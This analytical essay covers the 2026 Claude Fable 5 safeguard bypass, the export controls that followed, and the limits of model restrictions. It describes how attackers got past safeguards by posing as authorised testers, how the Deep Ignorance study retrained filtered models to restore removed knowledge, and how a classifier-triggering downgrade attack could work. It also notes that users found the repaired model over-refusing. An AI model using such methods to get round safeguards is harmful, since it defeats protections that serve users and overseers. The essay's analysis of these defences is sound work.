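Two days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers could have got the same results from weaker models. The government nevertheless imposed export controls, and nobody outside Anthropic could use the model for almost three weeks. Limits created by filtering a model's training data held better in a 2025 biology experiment, in which filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining. But open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in roughly four to seven months, so a limit on any single model is unlikely to be useful for much longer than that.

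### The launch and the bypass

Before releasing Fable 5 on June 9, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. And once the model was public, a thousand people spending an hour each would have roughly matched the bounty's testing time.

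On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with the administration, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Jassy was reportedly responding to a request for feedback. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

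The first known workaround therefore appeared within two days, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much of the withheld capability it recovered.

### The dispute on June 12

Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, met on June 12 to discuss the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with the administration. He argued that officials had misunderstood the problem, because the bypass did not disable all of the model's safeguards.

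The two sides give conflicting accounts of these calls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that he had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Another official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person familiar with Anthropic's position said officials had never asked the company to work with them and had given it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

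At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and for access by any foreign national, even inside the United States. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But the newspaper's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

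Officials had been considering sanctions for weeks because of a dispute over the full version. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* reported that they had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos. They then learned that about 50 more already had it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly revoked that company's access. The officials complained that Anthropic had taken days to identify the additional organisations, while a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name.

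This dispute may explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a bypass. A limit can also fail if access to the full version leaks from an organisation that has it, through the organisation's employees, contractors or passwords. Classifiers on the public version cannot prevent such a leak. Tom's Hardware noted that in April, outsiders had already used information from a data breach to gain unauthorised access to the restricted Mythos model.

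The two sides disagree about whether the government had approved the launch of Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had. Officials complained that the company had released the model without waiting for the review process in Trump's executive order of June 2, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. But the order called for voluntary reviews, and officials had not yet set up the body to carry them out.

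Most of the evidence is not public. Outsiders know Amazon's report mainly through Anthropic's description of it, and the NSA's conclusion only through an unnamed official. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos, but nobody has published evidence for this. Anthropic said officials did not mention this suspicion when they discussed the bypass.

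### What the bypass recovered

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

If this is right, the bypass recovered none of the capability that Anthropic was trying to withhold. Opus 4.8 handles blocked hacking requests, so a user gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into doing something that Opus 4.8 would also do.

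But easy tasks can't show whether the bypass would also have worked on requests that only Mythos 5 could fulfil. A better test would try it on such requests, for example the Firefox exploits that Mythos 5 wrote ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its account describes only the comparison with other models.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. Minor jailbreaks usually get answers to requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a safety margin. Sometimes they get answers to ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 to be minor.

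Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with the jailbreak than with other tools, including weaker AI models?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the model's answers into a real attack?
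- How easily can other people find or learn the technique?

The first question means that the same jailbreak would become less serious as other models improve. Amazon's bypass would score close to zero on that question if Anthropic's tests are right. Sacks rejected this approach and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He was judging what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic was judging what the researchers had got out of it.

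### An export control on a hosted model

The directive applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

A company could also be using Fable 5 without any employee opening it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might pass requests to the model. The law firm described the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

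It is unclear whether the government had the authority to issue the directive. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies. But the weights of such models stay in the United States while people around the world use them through cloud services, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access. The Commerce Department had given companies similar advice about rented chips before reversing its position in November. Anthropic complied with the directive, so no court has had to decide the question in this case.

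More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that the directive deprived defenders of the best tools. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." The shutdown also affected people outside security. Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who was using Fable 5 to build marketing software, told a reporter that losing it would slow him down.

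The full version, Mythos 5, came back first, on June 26, when Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use it again, including their foreign employees. The list contained over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The public had to wait until July 1 for the weaker version. One reason may be that the government could check the listed organisations by name, but for the public version it had to be convinced that the safeguards were adequate.

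### The return of Fable 5

Before the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their judgement of the old safeguards is notable because the same department had just taken the model off the market. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

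A block rate of 99% is less protective if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In practice, attempts with the same technique are not independent, and Anthropic monitors traffic for signs of an attack. But the figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic expects people to find others. It now pays outside researchers to look for them and has staff watching for reports day and night.

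The fix made the product worse for legitimate users. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier wrongly flagged more requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about programming and refused basic questions about biology. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards when it resolved its dispute with the government, possibly as a condition of doing so.

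### Retraining a filtered model

Anthropic could repair Fable 5, but a developer that publishes weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. The limits on those copies last only as long as training the missing capability back into the model is too difficult.

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after its main training. In circuit breaking, for example, they train the model to scramble its own internal activations when a forbidden subject comes up. Such methods tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and researchers have repeatedly undone them with at most a few hundred steps of further training. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, after it has processed a small batch of text.

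In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to retrain if it never learned the subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

1. They listed terms that are common in texts on potentially dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", and searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further attention.
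2. The strictest filter removed all the other documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to rescue harmless ones.
3. They tested the models on biology questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.
4. They then played the attacker and retrained the models on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subject. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

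Before the attack, the filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests and matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They then resisted the attack for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with knowledge removed after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text made circuit breaking fail, though it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model for its own work could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

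The filtered models had a different weakness. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage that contained each answer. The filtered models answered well, because they could still understand the subject when somebody supplied the facts. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods together withstood either attack alone:

| Attack | Circuit breaking | Filtered training data | Both |
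|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the subject | Fails early | Holds for 10,000 steps | Holds for 10,000 steps |
| Supplying a passage with the answer | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Retraining and supplying a passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row matters less than it seems, because an attacker who already has the right passage can read it. The weakness could also be useful to the provider of a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one model without the dangerous facts and letting only trusted users connect it to a database that contains them. The provider wouldn't need to train a second model for those users, and someone who stole the weights wouldn't get the facts.

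The retraining attack was quite small. It used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training text, and took 17 hours on two H200 chips. That would cost about $70 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for an H800. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

They think an attacker would struggle most to find the right documents. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. An attacker with the expertise to select it would probably already know much of what the retrained model could tell them. Filtering may therefore work best against people who have computing power but know little biology.

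These results come from small models that could not hold a conversation, and a different attack might have worked better. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Hy4, the filtered models from Moonshot and Tencent. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as O'Brien's models, so retraining it would take far more computing power.

### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering worked because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. They say general tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests, are different because they don't depend on precise facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

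The experiment did not cover hacking, which depends on both facts and skill. If a developer removes every document that explains how to exploit memory errors, the model still learns how programs use memory from millions of ordinary programs, and it learns from bug reports what happens when they use it wrongly. A model that reasons well can combine the two to work out an attack. It can't work out by reasoning which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, because someone had to do the experiment to find out.

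A model can also practise hacking without any text on the subject. An attack on a test program either works or fails, so a computer can score thousands of attempts automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning. A shortage of documents would therefore hinder an attacker much less in hacking than in biology.

The available results are consistent with this explanation. Filtering reduced O'Brien's models to guessing on one biology test, whereas K3.1 Pro still solved most of the problems in Moonshot's hacking test. But the comparison is loose, because Moonshot may have filtered only the data used later in the model's training.

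### How far open-weight models lag behind

A person who can't get past Fable 5's classifiers, and can't retrain a filtered model, can still wait for a better open-weight model. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate the wait in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for two models on cyber tasks. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited older estimates of 6 to 12 months. The gap may have narrowed, but the estimates don't all measure the same thing.

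The scores in Anthropic's and Moonshot's announcements give a similar figure. If the two companies ran the Chrome exploit test the same way, K3.1 Pro almost caught up with Mythos 5 in four and a half months, even though Moonshot had tried to weaken the model's hacking skills.

Such a model is the substitute in the formula *L* = min(*W*, *S*, *R*), and the lag gives a rough date for its arrival:

| Closed model | Release to trusted users | Open-weight equivalent with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
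|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 |

The lag starts when the closed model comes out, while *S* starts when the degraded version is released. If a developer gives a model to trusted users and releases a weakened public version two months later, two months of the lag have already passed. But the trusted users have spent those months fixing flaws, which may be the main benefit of the arrangement.

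Developers can renew the limit with each new model. If Anthropic releases a stronger model every few months and restricts that one too, the public will always be some months behind. This delay helps defenders who need a head start. It does less against a specific danger, such as an attack on one type of power station, because open-weight models will eventually be capable enough for that attack, even if the best closed model is far ahead of them by then.

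The lag may also grow. Moonshot and Tencent now filter their training data, and Alibaba kept its latest Qwen model private. If the leading open-weight developers all held back hacking skills, the substitute would arrive later. But a single developer that did not could undo much of the delay.

### Why the real gap may be larger

A lag measured on tests may underestimate the difference in real use, because test scores can overstate what a model knows. In the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, a program that always picked the longest of four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to remove the questions that models could answer without reading them. Developers who want to advertise a high score also have a reason to train their models on tasks that resemble well-known tests, which may not help much with unfamiliar work.

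The apparent gap between open-weight models and Mythos 5 also depends on the test. Opus 4.8 nearly matches Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but is far worse at writing Firefox exploits. An open-weight model that had just reached Opus 4.8's level would therefore seem close behind Mythos 5 on the first test and far behind on the second.

Practical obstacles add to the delay. An attacker needs chips to load a model as large as K3.1 Pro, software to run it, and tools that let it act on other computers, all of which come with a hosted model.

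In other ways, tests exaggerate the advantage of closed models. A criminal who runs an open-weight model faces no monitoring, has no account to lose and can retrain the model for a particular kind of attack. Most criminals also can't use Mythos 5, so they have to choose between an open-weight model and the public version of a closed one, and K3.1 Pro did far better on the Chrome test than Fable 5's fallback model. Stricter classifiers on Fable 5 would make little difference to this kind of work for an attacker with enough chips.

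## Do the older cases predict what will happen to reduced AI models?

The older cases are a fairly good guide to the future of open-weight models, which their developers can't recall or alter after release, and a poor guide to hosted ones. A single programmer could write a strong encryption program, but only a few companies can build an AI model close to the best. This difference weakens the prediction, which several writers made from the history of encryption in the summer of 2026, that limits on AI models would fail. Still, those few companies have been catching up with the best models within months, so the limits mostly delay the spread of the restricted capabilities. Defenders can use the delay to repair software, but repairs to open-source programs have so far been slow.

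### The argument from encryption

After the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, critics compared the decision with the encryption rules of the 1990s. Their combined argument has four premises:

- Other people can build the same capability, so withholding it only delays them.
- Software crosses borders too easily for a government to contain it.
- Attackers and defenders need the same skills, so no rule can stop one group without hindering the other.
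- Honest companies and customers obey the limit, while its real targets find a way round it.

If all four are true, the limit has serious drawbacks, protects hardly anyone and won't last. Weeraman (2026) says in *Because We Can* that this happened with encryption. Strong products were already available abroad, so the rules bound only American vendors and their foreign customers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, adds a later example. In 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, tried to restrict "intrusion software". Their definition was so vague that it covered legitimate security testing, and after protests the US Commerce Department withdrew the rule it had proposed.

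The critics have good evidence that substitutes exist. The June directive did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute had tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus article, and Mythos Preview had succeeded more often, so GPT-5.5 was a weaker substitute.

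Nobody can contain a model once its weights are published, but a provider can contain a hosted model because users never receive the file. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, mostly supports the comparison with encryption but concedes that a restriction on a hosted model is easier to enforce. A sponsored post published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, likewise says that a provider can withdraw access entirely. Anthropic did this worldwide in one evening, which no official could have done with PGP.

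Sherman (2026), in the Foreign Policy In Focus article *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that export controls have fared far worse on digital goods than on physical ones, because chips are heavy and hard to smuggle in large numbers, while a model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. Both claims are exaggerated. Smugglers may have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips into China, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take about three hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. That delay hardly matters, but the recipient also needs at least 18 H100s to load the weights, so a government that controls chips has some influence over who can run a large model.

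*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. This failed because a bank needs the same protection for a billion-dollar transfer as a government does for a top-secret message. Hacking raises the same problem, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers, whom it confidently linked to the Chinese state, had used its programming tool against about 30 organisations. They got past the safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. A classifier that reads only the request can't detect such a lie, but a provider can also check who the customer is, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do before they give anyone their least restricted models.

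The last premise does not distinguish between the limit's targets. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues against export controls but notes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups depend more on open ones. A limit that fails against a state can therefore still hold back a smaller group, such as a criminal gang.

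Such limits can work for decades. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the encryption rules, wrote that the United States tried for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption and succeeded for forty. At first, nearly all the customers for encryption were governments, and the United States accounted for more than half of the world's economy. Then the internet created huge civilian demand. Open-source programs also spread, often with no single manufacturer for officials to hold responsible. Even the US military wanted ordinary commercial products with good encryption, because custom ones were too expensive.

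However, for most of those forty years the government refused licences instead of approving weakened products, so that history is better evidence about refusals than about degraded versions. The 40-bit edition appeared only in 1992, when industry was already pressing for change, and may have been a sign that the government could no longer simply refuse.

Commentators also draw opposite conclusions from the court cases. EFF says the encryption cases helped establish that code is speech, and sees a similar problem in restricting AI models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says the debates that followed those cases settled that the government can control intangible code. Bernstein's case settled neither point, because the new rules of 2000 led the court to declare it moot before the larger panel could rehear it. The First Amendment restrains only the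 government, so it wouldn't stop a company from weakening its own model.

### Matching AI models to the older cases

Each way of weakening an AI model resembles a different older case:

| AI method | Nearest precedent | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering an open-weight model's training data | 40-bit export software | Nobody can recall the copies | The missing skill is not sitting intact inside the product |
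| A fallback on a hosted model | Selective Availability | The operator can change the limit for everyone at once | The provider can see its users and refuse some of them |
| Tuning a model to score just below a threshold | Nvidia's H20 | The maker aims at a number in a rule | A model's score depends on how people use it |

Fortify could unlock strong encryption in Netscape's export browser with a small patch because the browser already contained the strong cipher. But restoring a filtered model requires finding suitable documents or practice tasks and then retraining the model. The 2025 experiment with filtered models suggests that this is difficult in biology, but it is probably easier in hacking. Everyone also knew how weak a 40-bit key was, whereas outsiders can't tell exactly what Moonshot's filtering removed from K3.1 Pro.

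GPS satellites broadcast the same error to everyone, so a station at a known location could measure it and help others subtract it. Users of Fable 5 can't recover the stronger model's answer in a similar way, because the reply doesn't contain it when a hacking request falls back to Opus 4.8. They have to find a request that the classifier misses, and Anthropic can retrain the classifier once it notices. Unlike the GPS error, this control reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to watch what people ask. The ISACA post notes that Anthropic changed its privacy terms days after the June directive so that it could ask users to identify themselves.

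No developer seems to have announced a model tuned to score just below a legal limit. Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest, but Anthropic tried to reduce the model's hacking skill in general and published no target. Tuning a model to stay below a limit would be less reliable than Nvidia's tuning of the H20. Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications, and buyers of the H20 can't raise it, but a model's score on a hacking test can rise after release if users give it better instructions, more attempts or software that divides the work among several copies. Anthropic offers qualifying customers software of this kind for defensive work, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

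### How AI changes the causes of failure

Any fixed limit gradually weakens as technology improves. Diffie and Landau estimate that even in 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. AI makes this problem worse for limits that their makers can't adjust. A filtered open-weight model may become better at hacking as people write better tools for it, and a rule based on a fixed test score would soon apply to ordinary models. The problem is much smaller for hosted models, because the provider can change the limit at any time. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards within two months, whereas the 40-bit rule lasted more than four years before the government allowed longer keys.

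The danger from substitutes is smaller than it was for encryption but greater than for GPS or chips. One person could write PGP, while a competitor to Mythos 5 requires thousands of chips. But a developer that has the chips doesn't need to launch satellites or build chip factories, and open-weight models have recently lagged by only four to seven months. Developers can also train their models on a competitor's answers, as Just Security says DeepSeek did in part with OpenAI's o1 model. A degraded AI model can therefore help a competitor build the substitute, whereas a 40-bit browser taught its foreign buyers nothing about building a stronger one. The fallback gives some protection, since a competitor who asks Fable 5 about hacking gets answers from a weaker model.

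Limits on AI harm legitimate users more widely than export limits on encryption did, though probably for less time. A 40-bit key gave users weaker protection against eavesdroppers but still let them do their work, while a fallback can prevent a biologist or security tester from using the model at all. When Anthropic loosens a classifier, the old limit disappears for everyone, whereas code for weakened encryption remained forgotten on millions of servers before the FREAK attack.

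While the limit is in place, attackers may be able to use it against defenders. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads. A criminal could in principle add text that triggers the classifiers to a malicious program, so that a defender who asks Fable 5 to analyse the program gets help only from Opus 4.8. This would be a downgrade attack like FREAK, but it would force the use of a weaker model rather than a weaker key.

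Commercial pressure also works differently for AI companies. According to Diffie and Landau, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and if it had sold a stronger edition to Americans, foreign customers would have known they were getting less than the best. Companies had to persuade the government to change the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI set most of their own limits and can respond to unhappy customers within weeks, so the pressure to loosen those limits is stronger. But they also offer less restricted models to large security firms and operators of important infrastructure, the customers with the most reason to complain, which gives them a way to keep the strictest limits on the public for longer. American software makers in the 1990s had no such option for most of their foreign customers.

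Commercial pressure is strongest when a limit binds only one company. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus article, the June directive gave OpenAI an advantage while Anthropic's models were unavailable. Nvidia's supporters made a similar complaint about Huawei.

### Delay as the purpose

The critics assume that a limit has failed if others eventually get the capability, but Anthropic never expected to prevent this. When it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, it wrote that such capabilities would soon spread and that it wanted defenders to use them first. The plan was for Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software, and for that software's developers to repair them before attackers had an equally good model.

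A simple formula gives the share of flaws that defenders repair in time:

*F* = *r* × (*T* − *d*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of serious flaws the model can find, and *r* is the number developers repair each month. *T* is the defenders' lead in months, and *d* is the number of months users take to install a repair.

Suppose widely used open-source programs contain 4,000 serious flaws, which is close to Anthropic's May 2026 estimate of nearly 3,900 in the projects it had scanned. By May 22, about a month and a half after the programme began, developers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, a rate of about 50 repairs a month.

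| Lead (*T*) | Repairs per month (*r*) | Time to install (*d*) | Share repaired in time (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 12 months | 50 | 0 | 15% |
| 6 months | 500 | 0 | 75% |
| 6 months | 500 | 2 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 50 | 2 months | 5% |

The result depends mostly on the repair rate. Estimates of the lead range from four to seven months, which is less than a factor of two, but the repair rate could easily vary by a factor of ten. At 50 repairs a month, 85% of the flaws would still be open even after a one-year lead.

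Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to repair, which would leave plenty of time only if developers could work on all 4,000 flaws at once. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, and some of these volunteers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Anthropic expected the rate to rise, because developers usually have 90 days to repair a flaw before it becomes public and most of that time remained. It also thought its count missed some repairs that developers hadn't announced. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures when the programme was almost five months old. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws of all severities, or about 85 a month, while its public ledger listed 202. Neither number is evidence that repairs had become ten times faster. Garrity works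 for a company that sells data on software flaws, but he took both numbers from Anthropic.

Companies that repair their own software do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that Anthropic had tried to make worse at hacking, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders therefore don't always need the full version for repairs. They may need it to find the hardest flaws, but finding flaws is no longer what slows them down.

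The order of repairs also matters. Suppose the 4,000 flaws are spread over 1,000 programs, four in each, and developers repair 75% of them. If they choose flaws at random, only about 32% of the programs (0.75⁴) will have no serious flaw left. If they finish one program before starting the next, 75% will have none. Because an attacker may need only one flaw, repairing one program at a time protects many more people with the same amount of work.

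The number of serious flaws is also uncertain. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of findings as serious, while the software's developers had rated 51.3% of the same set as serious. Anthropic's estimate of 3,900 already relies mostly on checks by outside security firms, but the developers might consider fewer of those flaws serious. Halving *N* would double the share repaired in time, to 15% in the first row of the table.

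The security expert Bruce Schneier raises a more basic objection in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic has not released enough detail. If he is right, attackers could already use an equally good model, so there is no lead. Anthropic replies with results from outsiders such as Mozilla, which found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This shows that Mythos is better than Anthropic's older model, but not that it is better than every competitor's.

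Restricting access can even reduce the benefit of the delay. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and attention from improving computer security. In the formula, this would lengthen the lead but slow the repairs. At 50 repairs a month, defenders would gain far more from having more people fixing open-source software than from a few more months. Anthropic has partnered with the Open Source Security Foundation to help volunteers process the reports, but the results are not yet known.

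### The bias towards famous failures

People who argue from history tend to choose the cases they remember. In *H200*, Lewis proposes listing "salient examples of export control failures" before reconsidering the controls on chips. Such a list can't show how often controls fail, because it leaves out the controls that worked. The encryption rules and Selective Availability are themselves famous partly because so many people complained about them.

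Western controls on exports to Communist countries during the Cold War are a counterexample. Jamestown Foundation (2023) judges them successful, but adds that the Soviet and Chinese economies traded little with the West and that the Western countries acted together. Neither condition applies to AI now. China trades heavily with the West and has some of the best open-weight developers.

The bias can also make a limit look more successful than it is. TEA1 looked like a successful cipher for about 25 years because nobody had published its weakness. A limit that has caused no scandal may be working, or people may be secretly getting around it. Three less famous limits show how much the results vary.

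### Speed and altitude limits in GPS receivers

A missile could use an ordinary GPS receiver to find its target, so the United States limited the speed and altitude at which exported receivers could work. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* explains that a Trimble receiver stops giving a position if it calculates a speed above 1,000 knots (about 1,850 kilometres per hour) or an altitude above 18,000 metres. It then keeps restarting until it is back within both limits. A receiver on a slow balloon at 20,000 metres would therefore stop giving a position too.

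American customers could buy the full version. Adams (1996) reproduces a mailing-list message about one receiver's specification sheet, which listed versions available within the United States for speeds up to 25,000 knots.

The rule later changed, but some form of speed limit has lasted for at least 26 years. Inside GNSS reported that the Commerce Department was adding a control on airborne receivers that work above 600 metres per second, or about 1,170 knots. A presentation by the Office of Space Commerce (2022) links this limit to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among many countries to stop the spread of missiles.

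Hardly anyone has a reason to complain about the 1,000-knot limit on GPS receivers, because almost no civilian travels faster than that. The limit has lasted a long time, but that doesn't prove it stops missiles. It is built into the receiver, and a country that can build a missile may also be able to build a receiver without it.

### Resolution limits on satellite images

The United States also limited the detail in satellite images that American companies sold. For years the finest resolution allowed was 50 centimetres, so each pixel covered a square 50 centimetres wide. In 2013 the satellite company DigitalGlobe asked to sell images at 25 centimetres. The government agreed in June 2014, according to Spatial Source's *US relaxes limit on satellite resolution* (2014). The image reseller Apollo Mapping says the old limit had left American companies at a disadvantage as foreign competitors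 produced sharper images.

In 2020 the Commerce Department removed most of the remaining limits on resolution. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* adds that the new rules stopped the government from imposing further conditions once it had issued a licence. According to SpaceNews, the rules sorted satellites into three tiers and allowed temporary conditions, for up to three years, on the most advanced satellites, which no competitor could match. The first set of conditions expired in July 2023, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, removed 39 conditions. Breaking Defense reported that these included all the temporary limits on one common type of radar image.

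NOAA kept a list of foreign satellites to decide whether an American one had competition, and it counted only those whose images customers could buy. *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (NOAA, 2021) left out India's Cartosat-3, which could take images at 25 centimetres, because India gave outsiders very little access to the images.

Images of Israel have a separate limit. Under a US law passed in the 1990s, American companies may not sell images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) changed the limit from 2 metres to 40 centimetres. A car covers about two pixels at the old resolution and about 50 at the new one. Foreign companies were already selling images at the new resolution when officials changed the limit. American companies lose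 few sales under this kind of limit if officials update it promptly, but it protects Israel only until a foreign company sells something better.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia designed most of its new gaming graphics cards to slow down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners had been buying cards that it wanted to sell to gamers. It called this feature Lite Hash Rate.

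Nvidia caused the first failure by accidentally releasing a driver, the software that operates the card, without the limit, and then introduced an improved limiter. By August 2021, mining software could recover 70% of a card's full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The mining company NiceHash released a full workaround for most of the cards in May 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX* reported that one card's mining speed rose from between 85 and 88 million calculations per second to 117 million. Two newer cards had a revised limiter, but NiceHash soon recovered 90% of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

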